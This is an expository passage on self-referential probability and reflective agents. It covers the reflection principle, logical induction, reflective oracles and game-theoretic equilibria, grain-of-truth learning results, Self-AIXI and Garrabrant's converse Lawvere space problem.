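The argument about G shows that one paradox can be avoided, but the reflection principle has to hold for every sentence at once. Christiano and his co-authors use an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to prove that this is possible.

Let K be the set of all coherent probability assignments. Each assignment is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence, so K is part of an infinite-dimensional cube. For any assignment P, let F(P) be the set of assignments P′ in K that describe P correctly. This means that whenever a < P(φ) < b, P′ gives probability 1 to the sentence a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b. An assignment satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it belongs to its own set F(P). The theorem supplies such an assignment if these conditions hold:

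- K is compact and convex. The whole cube is compact if convergence means that the probability of each sentence converges. The requirements for coherence are equations that still hold after taking limits or averages, so K inherits compactness and is convex.
- F(P) is never empty. Take any model of the original theory, let Prob stand for the actual values of P in it, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is true in this model and 0 to the rest.
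- F(P) is convex. If two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does every average of them.
- F has a closed graph. Suppose the assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and that assignments P₁′, P₂′, … which describe them correctly approach P′. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n, so Pₙ′ gives probability 1 to a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b. The limit P′ does so too.

The last condition would fail with ≤, because P(φ) could equal a while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly below a. The correct descriptions of the Pₙ would then not show whether Prob(⌜φ⌝) was at least a. So the proof requires strict inequalities for the same reason that the system requires them to handle G.

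### What the reflection principle cannot provide

Later work found that systems of this kind have strange beliefs about numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses a sentence J that is equivalent to Prob(⌜J⌝) < 1. If P(J) were below 1, the system would be certain of this and therefore certain of J, so P(J) must be 1. The system is therefore certain that Prob(⌜J⌝) is below 1, since this is equivalent to J. By reflection, it is also certain that Prob(⌜J⌝) is above every rational number less than 1.

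No ordinary number fits this description, because a number that does must fall short of 1 by less than every ordinary fraction. Such numbers exist only in "non-standard" models of arithmetic, which contain infinitely large whole numbers. The post concludes that every coherent, reflective assignment gives probability 0 to any set of theories that are true of the standard numbers. The system may still be right about every statement of ordinary arithmetic, but it places all of its probability on worlds that contain infinitely large numbers.

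J also limits what the system can believe about itself. The reflection principle is a fact about P, but someone might want the system to believe a version of it about Prob, stated in the system's own language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system must give probability 0 to the conjunction of this inner principle and its own coherence. In a world where both held, the argument about J would apply to Prob, so Prob(⌜J⌝) would be 1 and J would be false. Since the system gives J probability 1, it must give such worlds probability 0. The post came out of a plan to build a system that gave its own reflection principle positive probability, then strengthen the system by repeatedly conditioning on that principle. The result rules out this plan, though a weaker inner principle might still work.

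Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Saul Kripke's method for theories of truth, which leaves some sentences undecided. For some sentences, her semantics settles only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1, not whether it is above 0 or below 1. This is cautious, but an agent that had to act on such a sentence would learn almost nothing from the semantics about its probability.

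The existence proof also gives no method for calculating P. This problem extends beyond Prob. Mercier and colleagues construct probabilities that depend only on what is provable, not on what is true, and find that some of these are definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that the probabilities be coherent at every moment. Its system outputs a new list of probabilities each day, which become coherent only in the limit. Each day's list is computable, so arithmetic can describe it without an extra symbol.

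"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds finitely many sentences to a list of proven ones. Each trader is an algorithm that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy covers finitely many sentences and gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices, including that day's.

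Many sentences never receive a proof or a disproof, so the value of a trader's shares may remain uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate the shares' value under every assignment of truth values consistent with what the prover has produced so far. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents each and 10 in ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in total. If the prover later establishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining assignment, so the trader has gained at least 5 dollars, even if nobody can ever prove φ or ψ separately.

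A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit but its possible gains are unlimited. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. A trader is polynomial-time if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

### Setting prices with Brouwer's theorem

The market maker has to set prices knowing how the trader will respond to them. Let x be the list of prices for the sentences in the trader's strategy, and let T_φ(x) be the number of shares in φ that it would buy at those prices, with a negative number for sales. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjusted price for each sentence:

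x_φ′ = max(0, min(1, x_φ + T_φ(x))).

This map raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping all prices in the range from 0 to 1. The map is continuous because the strategy is, and it takes a finite-dimensional cube to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the trader buys a share only if its price is already 1 dollar and sells one only if its price is already 0, so neither trade can make a profit, whatever turns out to be true.

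Suppose a trader buys 10(1/2 − x) shares in a single sentence when its price is x. The adjusted price is 5 − 9x, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the fixed point is 1/2. Repeating the adjustment from 0.51 does not lead to the fixed point, because the price moves to 0.41, then to 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1. If the trader instead bought one share whenever the price was below 1/2 and sold one otherwise, the adjustment would be the same map as in Garrabrant's left-or-right algorithm, which has no fixed point. This is why strategies must be continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see the prices, and argue that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs something like it.

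The fixed point may be irrational, in which case a program cannot write out all its digits. For example, if a trader buys 1 − 2x² shares at price x, the fixed point is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The market maker therefore looks for rational prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. On day 7 the limit is about 0.8 cents, and a price of 0.7 is close enough because the trader buys 0.02 shares and gains 0.6 cents if the sentence is true. On day 8 the limit is about 0.4 cents, so the market maker needs a better approximation.

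The search for such prices always ends. The trader's largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the exact fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all rational prices close enough to that point. A program can try the rational price lists one by one. Each check takes finite time because the strategy involves finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values. Over all days, the trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

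To defend against every efficient trader at once, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single "trading firm". The firm includes the k-th trader from day k onwards, in separate versions with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on. It scales down each version's trades so that the version can never lose more than its budget b, and gives it a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the versions can lose at most 2 dollars in total. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its versions could too, and that version's unlimited gains would eventually outweigh the others' losses, so the firm would also exploit the market. But the market maker sets prices so that the firm can gain at most 1 dollar in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

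### What a logical inductor believes about itself

For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. As with Garrabrant's left-or-right algorithm, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you should expect to be wrong. Your probability ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

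The price of χₙ is both consistent and informative. Once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can work out whether χₙ was true. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent infinitely often. G lacks this connection between probability and truth. P(G) is exactly 1/2, not below it, so if Prob stands for P, then G is false.

Logical inductors also learn to describe their own prices accurately, to within a margin that shrinks over time. If the price of a sentence on day n lies inside an interval and is farther than this margin from both endpoints, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the price being in that interval. The margin serves the same purpose as the strict inequalities in the reflection principle.

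Self-trust needs a similar margin. Roughly, a logical inductor's present probability for φ, conditional on its future probability for φ being above p, is at least about p. The exception is a sentence that is true exactly when its own future probability is below 1/2. Conditional on that future probability being exactly 1/2, the sentence is false and the inductor gives it a probability near 0, but conditional on it being extremely close to 1/2, the inductor gives the sentence about 1/2. The self-trust theorem therefore uses a condition that takes effect gradually as the future probability rises past p.

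This is more trust than an agent that acts only on proofs can have in its successor, but it is still limited. For any computable function f, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent never settles at 1, since Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The inductor's limiting beliefs are limit-computable, meaning that its daily prices approach them but nothing signals when a price is final. There is not even a computable rule for how long to wait until the price of every provable sentence is within a given distance of 1, because such a rule could be used to decide which sentences are provable.

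### From beliefs to decisions

Under the reflection principle, an agent can have coherent beliefs about an act that depends on those beliefs. Let G be the sentence "I go left", and suppose the agent goes left exactly when its probability for G is below 1/2. A reflective agent assigns G probability 1/2, but at that probability it goes right. Its belief is therefore coherent but isn't a fixed point of its self-prediction map, which has no fixed points. Other self-referential sentences allow several coherent beliefs, and the principle doesn't mention utility or give any reason to prefer one of them.

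Logical induction gives an agent computable forecasts of its own behaviour that improve over time. Garrabrant and colleagues state that it is not a decision-making algorithm. It does not choose which questions to think about, and its guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if all its prices were set to 0 on the 23rd day, so an agent that has to make one important decision on that day has no guarantee that its beliefs will be accurate.

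Comparing acts is harder still, because an agent choosing between left and right needs to know what would happen if it went left, even if it is going to go right. Once the inductor has worked out that the agent goes right, the price of "I go left" may be 0. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' definition of conditional probability, every outcome then has probability 1 given that the agent goes left, including both "I gain 10" and "I gain nothing". This definition is convenient for their theorems but doesn't help the agent choose. A small positive price avoids this problem, but the agent may still never test the conditional estimates, as in Demski's example of markets that choose policies. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open such questions about contradictory suppositions.

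Recent work on predictors that model themselves, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program's output probability is above a given threshold, even if the program queries the same oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite therefore acts on an actual coin toss, so the probability of 1/2 is accurate for it, unlike for G.

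## Reflective oracles and agents that model each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have read each other's code. If the second predicts that the first will play heads, the second plays tails. But if the first predicts that, it plays tails too. For every pair of choices, one player would do better by switching. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

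In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. The best-known kind determines whether any given ordinary program halts. A player with this oracle could predict an ordinary program, but not an opponent that uses the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from this problem. A reflective oracle also works for predicting such opponents, because it may answer some questions at random.

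### Two conditions on the oracle's answers

The machines in question can compute, toss a coin with any rational bias, and call the oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Let m be the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

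if m > p, then O answers 1 with certainty;

if m < p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

If m = p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. That probability is fixed for each query, and separate calls are independent even when they repeat the same query.

The contrary agent now has a consistent counterpart. Let L be the machine that queries O on (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the result. Kleene's recursion theorem lets L refer to its own code. If O returns 1 with probability r, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, O would have to return 1 with certainty, which would make 1 − r equal to 0. If 1 − r were below 1/2, O would have to return 0 with certainty, which would make 1 − r equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so r = 1/2 and L outputs each value half the time. A similar machine with a threshold of 0.7 outputs 1 with probability 0.7, because O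 returns 1 with probability 0.3.

If a machine asks the oracle about itself and repeats the answer instead of reversing it, then with a threshold of 1/2 the conditions hold when r is 0, 1/2 or 1, so there is more than one reflective oracle. The reflection principle allows the same three probabilities for a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is probable.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

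To prove that at least one reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues look for two lists of numbers at once. The first, query(M, p), gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the second, eval(M), gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. All these numbers lie between 0 and 1, so a pair of lists is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex.

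A set-valued map F sends each pair of lists to all the pairs (query′, eval′) that meet two conditions:

- query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- eval′(M) follows from the next step that M takes. If M halts with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) is that output. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes the machine N, eval′(M) = eval(N). If M tosses a coin or calls the oracle, eval′(M) is the average of eval for the two machines it might become, weighted by the coin's bias or by the value of query.

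For any given pair of lists, each number in the new pair is either fixed by these conditions or free to take any value from 0 to 1. So F always returns a non-empty set, and the set is convex because any average of permitted pairs is also permitted.

The graph of F is closed because the conditions on eval′ are equations that still hold in the limit, and the strict inequalities in the conditions on query′ can be handled as in the proof of the reflection principle. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions then gives a pair of lists that belongs to the set that F assigns to it.

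The remaining step is to check that eval gives the machines' true output probabilities. At the fixed point, induction on the number of steps T shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1 as T grows, so eval(M) equals that probability.

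The second list may look redundant, since the oracle's answers already determine how every machine behaves. But that dependence is not continuous. Take a machine that keeps asking one query until it gets the answer 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability r, the machine is certain to output 1 eventually. If r = 0, it runs forever. The step-by-step condition handles this case, because it requires only that

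eval = r × 1 + (1 − r) × eval.

When r is positive, the only solution is 1. When r is 0, every number is a solution, so the jump does no harm.

The proof therefore also covers machines that might not halt. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as if it output 1 with a specific probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Reflective oracles can therefore also differ in which probability they use, and this freedom is useful later.

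### A game whose equilibrium is an oracle

For a finite collection of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that uses only the existence of Nash equilibria. Suppose the collection has n queries, whose machines ask the oracle only about queries in the collection and call it at most B times each. The proof builds a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom plays 0 or 1. Every query (M, p) has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. The main player's payoff is p for playing 0 and the probability that M outputs 1 for playing 1. So in equilibrium the main player is certain to play 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and certain to play 0 if that probability is below p, as a reflective oracle must.

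The remaining players handle repeated oracle calls. If a machine calls the oracle twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 1, its output probability is x², where x is the main player's probability of playing 1. Expected payoffs in a game are linear in each player's own probability, so producing x² requires two independent players who each play 1 with probability x.

The game gives each main player B copies and gives each copy an opponent. A copy earns a point for matching its opponent. The opponent earns a point for matching the main player, but only if the copy and the main player play differently. If the copy played 1 more often than the main player, the opponent would do best to play 0, and then the copy would do best never to play 1. If the copy played 1 less often, it would do best always to play 1, by the same reasoning. In equilibrium, then, the copy and the main player play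 1 with the same probability.

This proof is constructive, since any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find the oracle's answers. For the machine L, the game has three players, and the main player chooses each of its actions with equal probability.

### From expected utility to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. Let W(a) be a machine that simulates what would happen if the agent took act a, with a equal to 0 or 1, and let u assign each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The agent could try to run W(0) and W(1) many times and compare the averages, but W may contain other agents that do the same, and the simulation might never end. Instead, a machine E outputs 1 with probability

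(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and the agent's act is whatever the oracle answers to the query (E, 1/2). E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. Suppose act 0 yields 20 dollars and act 1 yields 15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the 20 dollars. With more than two acts, the agent compares each one in turn with the best so far. Since each comparison takes one call to the oracle, the agent always halts, and other agents' models can safely include it.

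Two such agents can play matching pennies. Let x be the probability that the first plays heads and y the probability that the second does, with heads as act 1. Heads is worth y to the first player and tails 1 − y, so the first player's machine E outputs 1 with probability y. The second player's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would make the first player choose heads, so x would be 1. The second player would then choose tails, making y 0, which is a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0 and y would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So y = 1/2, and x must be 1/2 too, since otherwise the second player would not mix. Each player has a single best response unless the opponent plays heads with probability 1/2, and in that case the oracle supplies the randomness.

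In general, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' act probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries the agents make. They present this as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the environment. A game usually comes with a list of its players, but here W is a program, and some parts of it are agents. The result also fills a gap in the account of the traveller who avoids Death. He was indifferent, so he had no reason to choose one mixture over another. These agents let the oracle break the tie, and only certain ways of breaking it are consistent.

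The oracle does not make the agents more cooperative. W changes one agent's act and leaves the others' acts unchanged, so both agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even if their code is identical. Two FairBots cooperate because each bases its act on a proof about the other's act, and the agents here never look for such proofs.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn how the others play, a more realistic case than agents that know the whole game and each other's code. Their players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves and start with a prior over the strategies the others might follow. Each player updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility. If every prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash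 equilibrium.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose all players use priors over some class of strategies. The best response to such a prior may be outside the class, in which case the players have assigned zero probability to each other's strategies. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem, because it changes the prior and therefore the best response, which may again be outside the class. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it contains the best responses to priors over it.

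*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy either cooperates until a chosen round and then defects, or never defects first. If the other player defects earlier, it defects forever. The best response to someone who will probably defect in round 50 is to defect in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class covers only one known game and very few ways of playing it. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive probability.

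Computable strategies lead to the same difficulty, although they look like a natural compromise. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, has a prior over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with more weight on those with shorter programs. An environment containing another AIXI is not in this class, because AIXI's behaviour is too hard to compute. Two AIXIs that meet are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

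### A class that contains its own best responses

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem for a large class of strategies, namely all those that machines can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. In a later paper, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, judge that the 2016 version neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

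The solution needs a prior that covers the class and that a machine in the class can use. Without an oracle, such a prior can't be built, because no program can list exactly the machines that always produce a move. With a reflective oracle, every machine defines a strategy, because the oracle assigns any probability that the machine never halts to the possible moves. A player can find these completed probabilities by binary search. If a machine's completed probability of heads is 0.3, the oracle answers 0 at 1/2, 1 at 1/4 and 0 at 3/8, and after ten queries the player knows the value to within about 0.001. If a query equals the value exactly, the answer is random, but the value is still at one end of the remaining interval.

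Wyeth and colleagues use this to construct a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates it. This means that for each strategy π in the class, there is a positive number c such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects an opponent to follow ζ can therefore learn to predict any π in the class. If c is 1/1000, the total log loss of ζ's predictions, even over an endless game, is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, more than that of someone who knew π from the start.

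The best response to these beliefs must also be in the class. A player can estimate the value of each act to any accuracy, but if two acts are exactly tied, it could go on calculating forever without establishing the tie. So the player, like Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, asks the oracle whether a certain machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, which it does when the first act is better. The oracle always answers, and in a tie either answer is correct.

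Wyeth and colleagues then prove convergence in two settings. In the first, the players repeat a known game forever, with computable payoffs, and observe each other's moves. Each knows its own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. If they all start with ζ as their model of the others and maximise expected utility, then with probability 1 their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

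In the second setting, the players do not know the game, which may be a single endless game, and may not even know that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous and so never discover that they are wrong. The theorem instead applies to players that use Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. For any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best possible approaches 1 over time. The prior probabilities must sum to exactly 1, and the players must be able to calculate them with the oracle, since otherwise a draw might never finish.

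Earlier results seemed to rule out anything like this. John Nachbar showed that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together: the players learn to predict each other, the class survives simple changes such as renaming acts, every player always has a nearly best response in the class, and every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart that only takes acts to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability. A diagonal argument shows that the class of Wyeth and colleagues fails the last condition. Given a list of all the machines, one strategy in the class asks the oracle in round t what the t-th machine would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class comes from some machine on the list, and in that machine's round it takes an act to which the contrary strategy gives zero probability.

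Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. Rational players mix only when their acts are exactly tied, and small random changes to the payoffs make the probability of an exact tie zero. The players then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow perturbation by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can create the ties itself. Each player's beliefs average over all machines, including those that may never halt, and the oracle's choices about these machines can adjust the average until heads and tails have exactly equal value. This answers the objection, but only because the oracle adjusts the players' beliefs with perfect precision.

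### Approximating an oracle that no program can compute

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy. Then a program D could estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (D, 1/2), and output 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D's output would be fixed, so a reflective oracle would have to answer the query correctly with certainty, but D would then do the opposite, like the contrary program that defeats every forecaster. The machine L avoids this contradiction because it receives the oracle's answer but not the probability behind it. Even a machine that called the oracle a thousand times and reversed the majority would obtain only a frequency, so its output probability would still vary continuously with r.

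Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof from two possible outputs to any finite number. The proof uses a program that searches for the oracle's answers to a numbered list of all queries. At stage k, a candidate answers the first k queries with probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The program tests it by running the machines in those queries for k steps, and rejects it if the outputs so far contradict one of its answers, with an allowance for rounding. If the candidate passes, the program looks for one at stage k + 1 that differs from it by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ on each of the first k queries. If there is none, the program goes back and tries another candidate.

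Once k is large enough for the machine L to finish, the only values that pass are 1/2 and its two nearest neighbours on the grid. At stage 10 these neighbours are already within 0.001 of 1/2, and the search converges to 1/2 whichever of the three values it picks.

The search never runs out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a candidate that passes at every stage. The stages each have finitely many candidates, so the program returns to each one only finitely often. Its guesses therefore converge to a reflective oracle. This argument still relies on Kakutani's theorem to show that a reflective oracle exists.

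With this oracle, the Thompson-sampling strategies are also limit-computable. But a player who has to move by a deadline has no guarantee that its current guess about the oracle is close to the final one, just as a logical inductor's current prices may be far from their limits.

### Agents that predict their own acts

The players described so far are uncertain about each other but not about themselves. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that also learns to predict its own behaviour. Instead of planning all its later actions, it predicts how it will probably act and chooses the next action with the highest expected value given that prediction. Its self-model improves as it observes its own choices, so in effect it can look further ahead.

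For this to work, Self-AIXI needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning its self-model must give positive probability to the strategy it actually follows. Catt and colleagues assumed this. Wyeth and colleagues prove that using ζ as the self-model can meet this requirement, because some strategy that fits Self-AIXI's definition is computable with the oracle and so belongs to the class that ζ dominates. They do not prove that Self-AIXI ends up planning as well as AIXI. Proving that would require a further condition on how Self-AIXI values acts it does not expect to take, and nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of strategy and environment classes.

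Self-AIXI models itself and the world separately, whereas *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two models. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which generates both the agent's perceptions and its actions. An agent's own act can therefore be evidence about other agents, and the agents choose evidentially, judging each act by what it would indicate. Suppose such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used for FairBot (cooperating yields 2 if the twin cooperates and 0 if it defects, while defecting yields 3 or 1). Let a be the agent's credence that its twin cooperates if it does, and b its credence that the twin cooperates if it defects. The expected payoff is 2a for cooperating and 1 + 2b for defecting, so the agent cooperates if a exceeds b by more than 1/2. For Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, a and b are equal,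 so the expected payoff of defecting is always higher by 1.

The paper argues that a gap between a and b follows from preferring simple explanations. A program that describes a universe with two similar agents can use the same code for both, so it is shorter and gets more weight in the prior. This shows that the agent's act is some evidence about the other agent, but it doesn't show that the gap will exceed 1/2 in a particular game.

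The paper's convergence theorem is about "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, and those beliefs almost perfectly predict what it observes. Agents converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind, in a version that lets their shared history correlate their behaviour, if they plan over an infinite horizon and they and their environment are computable with the same reflective oracle. Their beliefs only have to be right about what actually happens in play. An agent that always cooperates with its twin gets no direct evidence about b, so it may be cooperating because of a belief it never tests, like the robot that never starts its motor.

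### Which oracle, and who shares it

Different reflective oracles can make the same agents behave differently. The game where Ann and Bob both prefer to coordinate but disagree about where has three Nash equilibria. Ann can play u and Bob l, Ann can play d and Bob r, or they can mix, with Ann choosing u two times in three and Bob choosing l one time in three. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. Their agents always reach some equilibrium, but the theory doesn't determine which, because that depends on the oracle.

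The oracle's choices about machines that never halt are even less constrained. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle makes it computable, since the oracle can encode the distribution in its answers about a machine that never halts. They prove that every distribution computable without an oracle is also computable with every reflective oracle, but they leave open whether this holds for any other distributions.

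*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative with less of this freedom. Its "reflective universal inductor" is a weighted mixture of predictions from machines that can all query the mixture itself. The oracle answers only whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above p. Machines that never produce a bit add nothing to the mixture, so the oracle no longer has to assign outputs to them. The paper proves that such an inductor exists for any prior that gives every machine positive weight and whose weights a program can approximate from below.

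This has two drawbacks. All agents must use the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle supports many. Also, for each bit, a machine must fix a limit on its oracle calls before making any, which rules out exact planning over an infinite horizon. Agents can still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium if they look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time, but the paper gives a counterexample for agents that always look the same number of steps ahead. The paper also leaves open whether a given prior determines a unique inductor.

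Sharing an oracle is a stronger assumption than it may appear. Suppose Ann's oracle leads to u and l, while Bob's leads to d and r. Each models the other as sharing the same oracle, so Ann plays u, Bob plays r, and both get nothing, even though each has chosen correctly by their own oracle. A common oracle therefore helps players coordinate, a role game theorists usually assign to common knowledge or convention.

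Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They find it more sensible for an agent that predicts itself, because it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment then need not contain an oracle, and the convergence results should still hold as long as the environment's behaviour is among the possibilities the agent considers.

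## The search for a space of agents that contains every policy

Agents with a reflective oracle can predict each other, but no program can compute the oracle. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked whether ordinary topology could provide such agents without an oracle. A topological space is a set together with a choice of which subsets count as open, and this choice determines which functions are continuous. Garrabrant wanted a space X with a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1], which he calls a converse Lawvere space. Qiaochu Yuan had asked the same question three years earlier, and Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela had mentioned it as an unsolved problem in a paper on Lawvere's theorem.

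### Agents that observe agents

Each point of X stands for an agent that can cooperate or defect. The agent observes only one other agent and then cooperates with some probability, so its policy is a function from X to [0, 1]. Let E(a, x) be the probability that a cooperates when it observes x. As in Lawvere's theorem, E is a table with a row and a column for every agent, and row a is the policy of a.

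Garrabrant requires E to be continuous, so that a small change in either agent makes only a small change in the probability. He also requires every continuous function from X to [0, 1] to appear as a row, so that some agent follows each continuous policy. For example, an agent might cooperate with x half as often as x cooperates with some fixed agent b. This policy, E(x, b)/2, is continuous, so X must contain an agent that follows it.

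Such a space would give a short proof of Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. For any continuous function g from [0, 1] to itself, the policy of cooperating with x with probability g(E(x, x)) is continuous, so some agent a follows it. By Lawvere's argument, E(a, a), the probability that the agent cooperates with a copy of itself, is a fixed point of g. For example, if g(p) = 1 − p, the agent cooperates with its copy half the time.

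This proof would connect the diagonal and topological families of fixed-point theorems. Brouwer's theorem already guarantees that every such g has a fixed point, and Garrabrant asks whether a table that lists every policy would explain why.

### Why Cantor's argument does not settle the question

Cantor's argument does not rule out such a space if the functions are continuous and take values in [0, 1], though Garrabrant says that people often guess from Cantor's theorem that no such space exists. Cantor proved that no set can be mapped onto the set of all its functions to {0, 1}. His proof relies on swapping 0 and 1, which has no fixed point, whereas every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has one by Brouwer's theorem.

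Counting doesn't rule out a converse Lawvere space either. A continuous function on the real line is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are only as many of these functions as there are real numbers. Each function could have its own real number as a label. The difficulty is choosing labels that make E continuous.

The answer is different if agents choose a point on a circle instead of a probability. A quarter turn is continuous and moves every point of the circle, so by Lawvere's theorem no space X has a continuous map onto the space of continuous functions from X to the circle. Garrabrant uses this to check proposed solutions, since any construction that would work just as well for the circle must contain a mistake.

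Diagonal arguments can still exclude particular spaces. Suppose the agents are infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and two strings are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. If E is continuous, there is a number n such that the first n digits of x determine E(x, x) to within 0.1. A contrary policy can estimate E(x, x) from these digits, then cooperate for certain if the estimate is below 1/2 and defect for certain otherwise. This policy is continuous because it depends on only n digits. If an agent a followed it, E(a, a) would be 1 when the estimate was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. In both cases the estimate would be off by at least 0.5, which contradicts the 0.1 bound, so no agent can follow this policy. The policy jumps from 0 to 1, but only between strings that are not close. In a converse Lawvere space, the agents have to be connected tightly enough to prevent such jumps.

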